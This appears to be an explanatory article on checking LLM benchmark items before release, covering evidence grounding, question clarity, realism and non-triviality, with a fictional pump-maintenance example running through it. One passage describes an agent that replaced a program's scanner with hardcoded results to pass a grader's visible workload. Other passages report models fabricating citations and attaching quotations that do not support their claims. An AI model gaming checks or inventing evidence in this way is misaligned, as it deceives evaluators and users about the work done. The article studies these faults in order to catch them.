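# Quality control of LLM evaluation datasets before release: groundedness, clarity, task realism and non-triviality

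## What does quality control before release decide?

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a set of test items that researchers use to measure what a large language model (LLM) can do. Each item consists of a question or task, its materials, a reference answer and a grading method. A model's score is normally the share of items it gets right, so flawed items make the score a less reliable measure of the model's ability. In a set of 100 equally weighted items with five wrong reference answers, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95, while a model that makes the same five mistakes can score 100.

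Quality control before release decides whether to accept each candidate item that has been written or generated for a dataset. Reviewers judge whether a model's success or failure on the item would be informative about the model. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, aims for grades that "measure model ability rather than dataset defects". Reviewers judge the item rather than any particular response to it. For *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, human reviewers checked all 403 remaining candidates individually. A question could fail because its reference answer lacked support, even if a model could still have produced a plausible answer.

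### The parts of an item

Suppose that a (fictional) cooling plant has 40 maintenance reports from a single year. Each begins with a header that holds a number, a date and the author's name, and continues with a few paragraphs of text. An item for this collection could look like this:

- Question: What caused the June pump failure, and which earlier report warned of it?
- Source material: the 40 reports.
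- Evidence, first passage (Report 19, 11 June): "Pump 2 stopped at 03:40. Drive-end bearing seized. Grease line blocked, bearing dry."
- Evidence, second passage (Report 13, 24 April): "Pump 2 drive-end bearing running hot, little grease getting through. Clear the line or it will seize."
- Reference answer: A blocked grease line left the bearing dry and it seized. Report 13 warned of this.
- Grader: a person or a model compares the response with the reference answer and gives the point only if both the cause and the report number are right.

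No other pump failed that June, and no other report before 11 June mentions the bearing or its grease line. The question states that the answer must give both the cause and the report, and the grader checks for nothing beyond that.

Items for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, also include a software environment. If the task were to file a repair order in the plant's maintenance program, the item would include the program, its data and a user account. The grader would probably be a script that checks the program's final state.

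A defect in the question tends to lower the scores of good responses. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) tested agents on coding tasks for which engineers had already merged a solution. Three engineering experts reviewed 58 verdicts by the automatic grader on 30 tasks and judged five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that were in the merged code but not in the task description. The experts found no response that the grader had wrongly passed. Five cases are few, and only one expert rated each task, but most of the 13 verdicts that the experts called arguable followed the same pattern.

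The usual problems with source material are gaps and contradictions. If Report 13 is missing from the folder, nobody can answer the second half of the pump question. For *APEX-Accounting*, three to five experts each did a handful of tasks with the shared files, which revealed contradictions and missing data.

The model under test normally never sees the evidence, so the evidence often has no direct effect on the score. It lets a reviewer confirm the reference answer without reading all 40 reports. If no report contains the cited passage, the reference answer has not been confirmed. Some benchmarks, however, grade the evidence an agent finds as well as its answer. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for 581 questions about the files of three composite computer users. In such a benchmark, a wrong evidence list lowers the scores of agents that searched well.

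A wrong reference answer turns the marking upside down: correct responses fail and responses with the same error pass. Statistics can sometimes expose this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took the results of 66 models on 567 items from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and computed the discrimination of each item. This is the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all the other items:

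r_i = corr(x_i, T − x_i)

where x_i is a model's score on item i and T is its total. A sound item should have a clearly positive value, and one of their examples reached 0.84. On two others, with values near zero or below it, the models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. An ambiguous question or a misleading cue can produce the same pattern, so the number tells a reviewer where to look and leaves the diagnosis open.

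A grader can be too strict for the instructions it comes with, as in *Benchmark Factory*, or so loose that it gives points for work the agent didn't do. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents try to make existing software faster, and one task used a program that computes statistics about source code. In a deliberate test of the grader, an agent replaced the program's scanner with code that returned the precomputed result for the Linux source tree. This code passed the workload the agent could see, and failed only when the grader ran the program on a second code base.

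A fault in the environment can make a task impossible for every model, for example when the task needs a function that the installed software lacks. For this reason, the reviewers in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business web applications, checked that the running application supported every record and operation a task mentions. If measurements vary too much, a lucky result could also be mistaken for an improvement. In each of the 99 *BOXBOX* tasks whose result is a running time, the timings of the unmodified software had a standard deviation below 10% of their mean.

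A score should count only failures caused by the model, but it is hard to identify the cause from a failed attempt alone. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of personal consumer tasks, has one model attempt the task with all its materials. Another model reviews the attempt and attributes each failure to the rubric (the list of grading criteria), the prompt or its context, the environment, or the model that attempted the task.

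### From candidate to release

In the protocol of Yang and colleagues, participants and expert annotators propose questions based on their own information needs, and language models propose more to fill gaps in coverage. Human annotators screen all the questions and merge duplicates. For each remaining question, they write an evidence record containing the smallest set of files and passages that justifies the answer. Other reviewers check the record, and an additional reviewer returns to the source files when two annotations conflict. Scripts confirm that the files exist and that page numbers and timestamps are within range. Each item is then accepted, revised or rejected, and humans do a fresh audit of a sample.

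Quality control therefore happens at several stages, and the same criterion can be applied twice with different strictness. At screening, Yang and colleagues require only that actual files can support a plausible answer. Before release, they require the files to support the answer fully. The stricter test would make little sense at screening, because the evidence record does not exist yet.

*AgenticVBench* (2026), a video post-production benchmark, instead organizes its gates mostly by the parts of each item. One gate covers the brief, another the video files and a third the grader, while experts review the task as a whole. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which tests agents on time-series analysis, eight automated gates check that the question, answer, evidence and data are consistent. Human reviewers then resolve the warnings and look for design faults that are hard to formalize.

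Many candidate items can be rejected before they are finished. *BOXBOX* started with 239 candidates and kept 100. Of the 139 rejections, 132 came during exploration and design, six during construction and calibration, and one at the end. Rejecting early makes sense when an item needs a working software environment, because it saves the work of building one.

### Four criteria

Most of these checks look for one of four properties.

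*Groundedness* means that the cited evidence exists and supports the reference answer. Without this check, evaluators could conclude that a model misread the source when it had declined to give an answer that the source does not support. The pump item is grounded because both passages appear in the reports as quoted and together support both parts of the answer.

*Clarity* means that competent readers interpret the item the same way and can tell what counts as a correct response. If an item is unclear, a model that reads the question in a different but reasonable way appears to lack ability. The benchmark of Yang and colleagues applies a practical version of this standard by requiring that a third party with access only to the released files be able to interpret the question.

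*Task realism* means the task resembles something a real user or professional would need done. It prevents people from taking a high score on a task nobody would want done as a sign of usefulness. For example, asking whether anyone had foreseen a pump failure is realistic because a maintenance manager might well want to know that afterwards.

*Non-triviality* means that nobody can answer the item without the ability it is meant to test. If an item fails this requirement, a model gets credit for reading and connecting documents when it has only looked up a label or remembered a fact. The headers in the pump collection narrow the search to June, but they contain neither the cause nor the warning.

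An item can have three of these properties and lack the fourth. For example, "Who wrote Report 19?" is grounded, clear and realistic enough, but it is trivial because the report's header names the author. Ungrounded or unclear items mostly deny points to responses that deserve them, while trivial items award points too easily. An unrealistic task may leave the score accurate and change only what one can infer from it.

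Yang and colleagues use all four names in their release protocol and add a fifth criterion, privacy safety. Because this is only one benchmark's protocol, the four are best treated as a working set, not a standard. Other benchmark papers divide the same concerns differently. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, at least two experts check each task for feasibility, clear instructions, a correct expected output and objective gradability. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, relies on a reference solution that must run reproducibly and pass every hidden test. This solution serves roughly the same purpose as a supporting passage for a question about documents. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which concerns machine-generated benchmarks, has separate criteria for whether the materials contribute to the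 answer and whether a solution needs the intended ability.

The table gives approximate equivalents. A dash means that the protocol's listed criteria contain no close match.

| Protocol | Groundedness | Clarity | Task realism | Non-triviality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SaaS-Bench* | Records and operations exist in the application | Description covers every graded checkpoint | Genuine professional workflow | – |
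| *ProSoftArena* | Output alignment | Instructional clarity | – | – |
| *LifeVal* | Accuracy | Fairness | Realism | – |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | Reference solution passes all hidden tests | Instructions match the grader | – | Task needs genuine work |
| *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* | Item correctness | Item correctness (one valid option) | – | Evidence correspondence, task alignment |

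Some requirements, such as stable timing in *BOXBOX*, fall outside the four criteria. Difficulty is also separate from them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level questions, put its submissions through two rounds of human review because a question that models get wrong may not test advanced knowledge.

### Item review in educational testing

People who write exams for humans have dealt with these problems for much longer. *History of the Standards* (AERA, APA and NCME) traces the joint testing standards of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement from 1966 to the July 2014 edition. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) lists that edition's six steps of test development, the fifth of which is item screening. Reviewers check each item for clarity, fit with the test's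 purpose, grammar, offensive language and bias. Test developers also consider item statistics such as difficulty and discrimination. For a new test, a sample of the intended test-takers usually tries the items first.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of what American school students know, does this on a large scale. At NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs it, test developers and outside specialists review and revise the items and their scoring guides. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Developing NAEP Test Questions* describes four groups of outside reviewers, one of which has 100 to 150 state and district representatives. The items then go through editorial and fairness reviews, followed by a pilot. In most subjects about 500 students answer each pilot item, but in reading and mathematics at grades 4 and 8 NCES has used at least 1,500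 since 2009.

Jiang and colleagues want AI evaluation to adopt both parts of this practice, the expert review and the statistics from trial runs. Their results suggest that expert review alone may not be enough. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, went through expert item review and has far fewer items with low or negative discrimination than MMLU, but some of its items still discriminated poorly among 72 models. Some of these items may not be faulty, since an item that nearly every model gets right cannot separate strong models from weak ones. The comparison with NAEP is also limited because a pilot with students samples a fairly stable population, while the population of models changes every few months.

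Language models then began to write items themselves. Automatic item generation is older than LLMs, but earlier systems swapped numbers or words in fixed templates (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025, *STAIR-AIG*). An LLM can produce the question, the answer and a supporting quotation together, and none of the three has to come from the source. One of the grounds for rejection in Yang and colleagues' protocol is therefore hallucinated evidence, meaning a quotation, source or inference that the source material does not contain or support. Their models worked from file paths, timestamps, folder structure, sample questions and small batches of files that an annotator had picked. A model given this material might easily write questions about file names, and the prompts forbade such questions.

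Models can also review items, but Kim and colleagues found them lenient. One human expert and four OpenAI models rated the same 24 machine-written items for a critical-thinking test. The expert gave two of the 18 multiple-choice items the lowest overall rating, and no model gave any of them that rating. The expert's complaints included vague jargon, which is a failure of clarity, and an answer that appeared word for word in the passage, which is a failure of non-triviality. The comparison is small and dated, since it used one expert and models from 2025 or earlier.

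Drafts that are easy to generate also shift the work from writing to checking. For *Self in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding in drone video, two experts independently reviewed each of 6,174 generated question-and-answer pairs. They approved 31.5% of the pairs unchanged.

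## Does the cited evidence support the answer?

To check an item for groundedness, a reviewer answers six questions in order, because there is little point in debating what a passage proves before confirming that it exists.

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Is the quoted passage in it?
3. Does the passage support the part of the answer that rests on it?
4. Do the passages together suffice for the whole answer?
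5. Is each passage necessary?
6. Does any other passage support a different answer?

A script can settle questions 1 and 2 by string matching if the collection is closed, as with the 40 maintenance reports. It can confirm that Report 13 exists and contains the words "Clear the line or it will seize." For the other four questions, a person or a model has to judge meaning. For example, string matching can't show that these words warned of the June failure, or that no other report also warned of it.

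### Finding the source and the quotation

Checking that a cited source exists is easy when the sources are files in a folder, but harder when a generator cites published literature from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested the references that models gave without web search. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered only about half the time.

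A failed lookup does not prove that a source is invented, because every index has gaps, though a gap cannot make an invented source look real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sorted 40,840 citations into real (21.7%), fabricated (42.9%) and unverifiable (35.4%). It counted legal citations as unverifiable if they had no match in CourtListener, a database of American court opinions, which kept real but obscure opinions out of the fabricated group. If an item's source does not turn up, it is better to hold the item as undecided than to reject it at once.

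Loose title matching can make an invented source look real. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared three thresholds for title similarity on the same 115 citations and settled on 90%. With an 80% threshold, 21% of the citations were invented but passed as real. With a 95% threshold, the check recognized only 82.4% of the real citations, because a different subtitle or a formatting error could prevent a match.

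Quotations raise the same problem. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built 1,915 legal reasoning items from Canadian federal statutes and found that a plain search for the quoted string was too strict. The model that wrote the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text between them. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but the result is not a continuous string in the source. They therefore sorted quotations into six tiers:

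- Exact: the quotation appears character for character.
- Normalised: it matches once the script ignores spacing and text formatting.
- Cleaned: it matches once the script also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- Assembled: it consists of separate fragments, each of which appears verbatim.
- Partial: the script finds at least half of the fragments.
- Unsupported: none of the above.

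Xu and colleagues removed every question with a partial or unsupported quotation. One model wrote the questions and another wrote the answers, so the researchers checked each model's quotations separately to trace failures to the question or answer stage. Quotations in the assembled tier still carry some risk, because the words omitted between two genuine fragments may contain an exception.

Other dataset builders accept any passage that is similar enough. For *ChemQuests* (2025), a set of chemistry questions based on preprints, a script first looked for an exact match between each answer and its source, then for one with more than 80% similarity. It kept 952 of 1,550 question-and-answer pairs. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that turns documents into test questions, uses the average similarity of an item's N citations:

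score = (1/N) × Σ PartialRatio(c_i, c)

where c_i is a citation, c is the source text, and PartialRatio measures how closely the citation matches the most similar stretch of the source. An item stays in if it scores above 0.85. Averaging seems a poor choice for this purpose. An item with one exact quotation (1.0) and another that matches only 71% scores 0.855 and passes. Even a high score for a single quotation can mislead. Changing "Pump 2" to "Pump 3" in the first sentence of the warning alters one character out of 68, so the similarity stays above 98%, but the sentence now concerns a different machine.

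Human raters judged about 85% of the questions that passed the *YourBench* filter to be valid. The rest failed on clarity, answerability, logic or citations. Models from early 2025 or before generated the questions, so the rate is dated.

Despite these problems, a script is more reliable than a model for checking whether certain words are on a page. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, legal passages with citations to the wrong page. GPT-5 wrongly accepted some hard cases in which the passage contained a verbatim quotation. In 92% of these, the quotation was not on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error with very little computation. One such page was about casino competition in Atlantic City. To support its verdict, GPT-5 quoted a sentence about misrepresentation that was not on the page either.

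### From a real quotation to a supported answer

Even when an answer quotes its source accurately, the quotations may not fully support its claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model's quotations fully supported 78.3%. Claude Opus 5 recommended, for example, telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, to be started from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but did not include the 12th week.

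Claude Opus 5 failed to fully support 401 claims, and 347 of these had an unsupported addition like this one. In the others, Claude Opus 5 had made a recommendation stronger, applied it to a wider group of patients or turned an association into a cause. A model made these judgements, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. When a model searched those sections again for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were supported rose to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues studied answers for clinicians, but a generator that writes a benchmark item with supporting quotations has a similar task. A reviewer who finds a claim that the quotations don't support should therefore look for evidence in the source before rejecting the item.

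Unsupported claims are easier to find when the answer is split into small pieces. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that carry citations. A model splits each sentence at its citation marks and rewrites each piece as a "key point" that makes sense on its own. The model then receives one key point and one cited document at a time, and must label the key point as grounded or not without inferring anything beyond the text. A key point is kept if at least one document supports it. Because the model judges each pair separately, support for one key point does not count as support for another from the same sentence.

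Wikipedia's editors had chosen these citations, yet a noticeable share failed the check, usually because the website was offline, its text had loaded only in part, or the evidence was in a video. An item can thus be ungrounded in the files that a benchmark supplies even if its citation was sound when someone wrote it.

Two annotators then reviewed each of 200 finished items, and 189 met all the criteria. Ten questions were malformed, and one item had more than one valid answer. But the annotators compared the answers with the key points, not with the original documents, so the pass rate is weak evidence that the model had labelled the key points correctly.

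### Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

The last three questions concern the evidence as a set. Let E = {e_1, …, e_n} be the cited passages and a the reference answer. E is sufficient if it determines a. A passage e_i is necessary if E without e_i no longer determines a.

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both properties by experiment. Its 481 questions are about long incident reports and literary works, with the evidence spread over distant passages. One question asks for a comparison of two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent character look guilty. In the first, an aunt burns letters, so a young man appears to have defied an order he never received. In the second, a marriage certificate and an account of lost wartime contact clear a woman's name. Two of the five relevant passages come about 9% of the way into the text, and the other three come after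 80%.

To test whether the evidence is sufficient, Chen and colleagues give strong models the question and all the relevant passages, so the models do not have to search. If the models still cannot produce the core of the answer in this *evidence-conditioned test*, the item is probably unanswerable or its rubric is faulty.

The *leave-one-out test* checks whether each passage is necessary. It removes the passages one at a time, and the item fails if the remaining passages still determine the answer. The burnt letters, for example, are necessary because nobody can explain how the two episodes differ without them. A further test gives models one passage at a time and rejects the item if any single passage is enough to answer it.

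The single-passage test and leave-one-out can disagree because models' answers are not logically consistent and because Chen and colleagues score the single passages against only the core facts of the answer. Otherwise the single-passage test would add nothing to leave-one-out, since if all the passages but one do not determine the answer, no single passage among them can.

The pump item may not pass the leave-one-out test. Without Report 13, nobody can identify the warning. Without Report 19, a reader could still guess the cause from the prediction in Report 13 that the bearing will seize if the grease line is not cleared, although only Report 19 shows that this happened. A strict reviewer would ask for a detail that appears only in Report 19, such as the time the pump stopped.

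An unnecessary passage does not make an answer wrong, but it matters when an item is supposed to require several documents, or when the grader also scores the evidence, as in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The annotators for Do and colleagues applied a looser standard of necessity, ticking every key point that contained any useful information.

Chen and colleagues started with 3,506 candidates, and only 13.7% passed all their checks. The most common reasons for rejection included a single passage that already determined the answer, a paraphrased fact that went beyond the source, and a plausible causal link that the text didn't support. Other candidates failed closed-book tests, in which models answer without the document.

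Uniqueness is harder to check, because the evidence record lists only passages that support the reference answer. If a report from March had also warned about the grease line, "Report 13" would be one of two correct answers, and every quotation in the record would still match. Do et al. use a model to judge from a question's wording whether it has a single answer. This catches a question about "the film that premiered at Cannes", since many films did. But the model does not search the sources for other correct answers. The reviewers in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* count an item as wrong if a second option also meets the criterion in the question.

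For open questions, a script can list every passage that mentions the same terms for someone to read. In the pump collection, a search for "grease" and "bearing" would find most candidates for a second warning, but it would miss a report containing the phrase "poor lubrication at the drive end".

For some items, the correct conclusion is "this cannot be determined". In 334 of the items by Xu and colleagues, the scenario leaves out a fact that the statute requires, and a good response points out the gap. The sufficiency test is reversed for these items, which are faulty if the statute and the stated facts do settle the matter. A quotation cannot prove that something is missing, so a model had to check for this fault using the full text of the act, and it checked only a sample of the items.

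### The forms of hallucinated evidence

Hallucinated evidence can fail at any of the first three questions. The table gives an example of each form from the pump collection.

| Form | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A citation of Report 41, in a collection of 40 | Does the source exist? |
| Invented quotation | "Pump 2 vibrating badly", attributed to Report 13 | Is the passage in it? |
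| Real passage that does not support the claim | Report 13 as proof that the pump stopped at 03:40 | Does the passage support the answer? |
| Inference that the text does not license | Report 19 as proof that the crew had ignored a warning | Does the passage support the answer? |
| Information unavailable at the time | Report 19 as evidence of what an engineer knew in April | Does the passage support the answer, given the dates? |

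The last form is easy to miss because the source is real, the quotation is exact and the fact is true. It matters a great deal in *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark about 151 film screenplays, because many of the questions concern what a character knows or wants at a certain point in the story, and a later scene cannot explain an earlier decision. *STAGE* defines hallucination to include plausible but unsupported story logic, knowledge from outside the screenplay, and information from the future. If an item records the date or scene its question concerns, an automated check can at least flag any later evidence.

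Many errors are smaller than these examples. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19 ways of corrupting a claim to test whether a checker detects the error. They include citing a real page on the wrong topic, swapping cause and effect, presenting old information as current, and getting a single detail wrong.

Generators produce such evidence partly because they write the whole item at once. *YourBench* describes this step as drawing a question q, an answer a and citations cit together:

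(q, a, cit) ~ p(· | prompt, S, c)

where S is a summary of the document and c is the section in front of the model. The model writes word by word, and each word has to fit the words before it. If it writes the answer first, it will tend to continue with a quotation that suits the answer. The source text in the prompt makes copying likely, but no step compares the quotation with the source. The model may also have taken the answer from the summary, or from what it learned in training, and then have to find support for it in a section that contains none.

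Errors of this kind are hard to see in the finished item because the same model wrote the question, answer and quotation to fit together. A reviewer who reads only the item will probably find it convincing.

Requiring a set number of questions can make this worse when a source has little usable material. Xu and colleagues therefore set only a maximum per statute. Their generator could write fewer questions if it gave a reason, or skip a statute, for instance because the text was too short or depended on other documents.

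### Recording the evidence first

Another remedy is to collect and check the evidence before writing the question. Chen and colleagues have models extract events, quotations and relations from each part of a document, along with their positions in the text. They keep a link between two facts only if the surrounding text supports it, and reviewers check that causes and effects are not reversed. The question, answer and rubric are written last. A model can still misread the passages at that stage, but it no longer has to find support for an answer it has already written.

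A pilot for *STAGE* compared two ways of generating items from five screenplays, three in English and two in Chinese. One set was generated directly from the raw text, and the other from a structured record of the story in which every event carried a reference to its scenes. Hallucinations appeared in 36.0% of the items from raw text and 5.8% of those from the record. Grounded accuracy, judged against the evidence in the screenplay, was 62.5% for raw text and 94.2% for the record. Items from the record also took more reasoning steps, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.5 for those from raw text, so the improvement did not come from asking easier questions.

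The scene references also helped the reviewers. Experts needed 1.8 minutes to verify an item instead of 5.4, and their agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

These figures come from only five screenplays. Items from the same film are likely to share errors, so one difficult screenplay could shift the percentages considerably, and it is unclear whether the result would carry over to contracts or maintenance reports. The hallucination rate and grounded accuracy also measure nearly the same thing, since they add up to 98.5% for raw text and 100% for the record. The difference between raw text and the record is large enough that some benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

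It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped, because the pilot tested the record's repeated extraction, automatic repairs and human corrections together. The 3.6 minutes saved per item do not include the time spent building the record, so the method saves time overall only if one record is used for many items. Scene references might also raise agreement simply by sending both reviewers to the same passages. Reviewers can then confirm an answer faster, but they could miss a scene elsewhere that contradicts it. For the full benchmark, annotators still checked all 5,010 questions of this type by hand, accepting most and revising or replacing the rest.

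### A quotation that is not in the report

Suppose Report 13 read only: "Pump 2 drive-end bearing greased. Running normally." The unchanged candidate item would still attribute "Clear the line or it will seize" to Report 13 and give that report as the answer to the second half of the question.

A script finds Report 13 but doesn't find the quotation in it, even when ignoring spacing and punctuation. The next step is to search the other 39 reports for the quotation, before anyone considers whether it amounts to a warning.

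If the words are in Report 15, from May, the generator copied a real passage and gave it the wrong report number. The reference answer also names Report 13, so the reviewer has to correct both the citation and the answer. The reviewer then has to repeat the remaining checks, because the corrected item makes a different claim about which report contained the warning.

If no report contains the quoted words, someone has to read every report from before the failure to check whether any contains the same warning in different words. If one does, they replace the invented quotation with its actual wording and change the reference answer to name that report.

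If there was no warning, the question has a false premise. A model that read all 40 reports and answered that none had warned of the failure would be right, but the grader would mark it wrong. The first half of the question is still sound because Report 19 contains the cause. The reviewer can shorten the question to "What caused the June pump failure?", which Report 19 alone answers, or reject the item if the dataset needs questions that connect several documents.

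## Is the question clear enough to have one defensible answer?

A question can allow more than one defensible answer even when every quotation behind the reference answer is real and relevant. A groundedness check starts from the reference answer and looks for support, so the reviewer checks clarity separately, by starting from the question and looking for other answers that a competent reader could defend.

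### Four faults and their repairs

Reviewers often use the word "ambiguous" for four faults that need different repairs.

*Ambiguous wording* means that a word or phrase can be read in more than one way. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", which could be about a football team or a baseball team. The question in the paper's title comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and doesn't specify which championship, which year or what "richest" means. The reference answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as wrong.

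*Missing information* means that the question lacks something every answer depends on. "What's the capital?" contains no ambiguous word, but it names no country.

A question *cannot stand alone* if it is complete only for someone who has the source passage open. Generators easily write such questions because their prompt contains the passage. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: "Who was born in Egypt and lived in the sixth century AH?" The reference answer is Ibn al-Kizani, the only person the passage mentions, but a great many other people fit the description. Whether a question stands alone depends on what the solver receives. For example, a question about "the June pump failure" is clear only to a solver who has the 40 maintenance reports.

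In the fourth fault, the question is fine but the *grader requires something the question doesn't specify*. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its generated command-line tasks for training agents. The task was to write a script that archives project folders and produces a report in JSON, a text format in which each value has a named key. The instruction described the report's contents in ordinary words, including a count of the projects successfully archived. The tests accepted only the key "archived_successfully" for this count, but all five attempts by GPT-5.4 used "successfully_archived". The tests also required three other unstated details, such as the status "ok" where the attempts had "success" or "archived". All five attempts failed the same two tests.

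The pump collection could produce all four faults:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "When did the trouble with Pump 2 start?" (the hot bearing in April, or the stoppage in June) | Name the event |
| Missing information | "What caused the pump failure?", if pumps failed in several months | Add the month |
| Cannot stand alone | "What did the technician expect to happen?", written with Report 13 open | Name the pump and the occasion |
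| Grader demands more | The grader also requires the time, 03:40 | Ask for the time, or stop grading it |

Rubrics written by models often add requirements that the task doesn't include. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls these "phantom criteria". One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric added three criteria, for ticket information, event links and Spotify links. If each of these carried the same points as each of the two requested results, an agent that did exactly what the user asked would score 40%. Rosset and colleagues now tell the rubric writer to include only what the task requires.

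A grader may still require things the question leaves unstated if a competent reader would know them. For example, the prompts in *APEX-Accounting* do not explain standard accounting methods, although every rubric criterion must grade only what the prompt asks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a large collection of agent benchmarks, attributes a failed attempt to a flaw in the item only if two conditions hold. The result must satisfy the instruction as a competent reader would understand it, and the failed requirement must be absent from the instruction or contradict it. It does not count doubtful cases against the item.

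That default protects hard items from complaints of unfairness. But the rule puts purely formatting mismatches in a separate category, so it might not classify the archive task as underspecified, even though no agent could have reliably guessed the key names.

Writers can also prevent the fault by basing the instruction and the grader on the same document or program. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses the standard version of the database program SQLite as one such source. A final review confirms that every graded behavior is either stated in the instruction or follows from this source.

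### An attempt by someone who has not seen the answer

The strongest test of clarity is to have someone solve the item using only the question and materials. A reviewer who has seen the reference answer tends to read the question in the way that makes that answer right. A solver who hasn't seen it has to choose a reading, and grading their answer shows whether they read the question as the writer intended.

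People and models are poor judges of the clarity of items they wrote. Shen and colleagues ran each reference solution against its tests, and the solution to the archive task passed because the same model had written both the solution and the tests. Asking the model to check its own instructions for ambiguity also failed consistently. A separate model with no memory of writing the task worked better. It read the instruction, the tests and the logs of failed attempts for tasks that every attempt had failed, and attributed the failures on 94 of these tasks, around 2%, to a design flaw rather than difficulty. This review would have missed a flawed task that one attempt passed by luck.

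A solver's answer can differ from the reference answer because the question is unclear, the reference answer is wrong or the solver made a mistake. To find out which, a reviewer asks how the solver understood the question and which passages the solver used. If the solver's reading is reasonable but differs from the writer's, the question is unclear. If they read it the same way, the reviewer checks the source. Suppose the question asks which report contains a warning about a particular pump, and the reference answer is Report 13 but the solver answers Report 15. If Report 15 is about a different pump, the solver made a mistake. If Report 15 contains the warning and Report 13 does not, the reference answer is wrong. If both reports contain it, the question has two correct answers.

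For *APEX-Accounting*, independent experts solved 20 finished tasks using only the prompt and the files. Their answers matched the reference answers on every criterion in 19 tasks. In the other task, they differed on 3 of 19 criteria, or 1.1% of the 276 criteria across all 20 tasks, and the team sent that task back for revision.

This is good evidence that accountants can solve the tasks with the files supplied. It is weaker evidence that each task has only one defensible answer, because a single solver may happen to choose the writer's reading. If a share p of competent readers understands a question as intended, the probability that k independent solvers all do so is

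P(no disagreement) = p^k

If one reader in ten would understand the question differently, two solvers working independently will both take the common reading 81% of the time, and their answers won't reveal the ambiguity. It therefore helps to ask solvers to note any other reading they considered.

*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 374 tasks based on questions that people posted online. Two respondents answer each task without a reference answer, and if they disagree, a third checks whether the task is ambiguous and gives the final answer. But unless someone also rewrites the ambiguous question, a model can still choose the other reading and lose the point.

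Human participants solved only 69.25% of the finished LiveAgentBench tasks. On tasks this hard, many disagreements may come from solvers' mistakes, so a reviewer should not treat each one as proof of an unclear question.

### Six criteria for factual questions

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues applied blind answering to short factual questions in nine languages. Their benchmark, KoLasSimpleQA, starts from Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o extracts facts as triples, such as (Lombardy, capital is, Milan), and turns each into a question: "What is the capital city of the Lombardy region?" Each question must meet six criteria:

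- Triple consistency: the question uses the first entity and the relation, and the answer is the second entity.
- Self-sufficiency: the question contains everything a reader needs to answer it.
- Non-triviality: the question is not too simple and does not reveal its answer.
- Objectivity: the answer is a verifiable fact and not an opinion.
- Temporal stability: the answer does not change over time. "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" needs a season number.
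- Answer uniqueness: only one answer is correct. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be asking for Chicago or for the law firm where they worked, so the question should ask for "which city" or "which company".

Reviewers can easily overlook that a question with one correct answer on the day of the review can have a different one a year later.

GPT-4o first removes questions that fail the criteria. Two native speakers then check each remaining question without seeing the reference answer. If they consider it sound, they answer it, using a search engine if necessary and citing their sources. A model compares their answers with the reference answer, and the question stays in only if both match. The final set has 2,147 questions.

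This procedure does not require anyone to find out why an answer differed. It makes sense when a model can easily write another question, but it would waste a lot of the work experts put into writing accounting tasks by hand.

It also lets some unclear questions through. One published example asks who received the Pulitzer Prize in 1932 and gives Pearl S. Buck as the answer. She won the prize for the novel, but the Pulitzers have several categories, so other winners are equally correct. Annotators probably agreed on Buck because she is the best-known winner from that year.

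### The cost of clarity

Adding detail makes a question clearer but can make it easier. "Which report warned that the blocked grease line would make the bearing seize?" has only one answer in the pump collection, but it reveals the cause of the failure. A useful rule is to add only what the person asking would know beforehand. A maintenance manager, for example, would know which pump had failed but not why.

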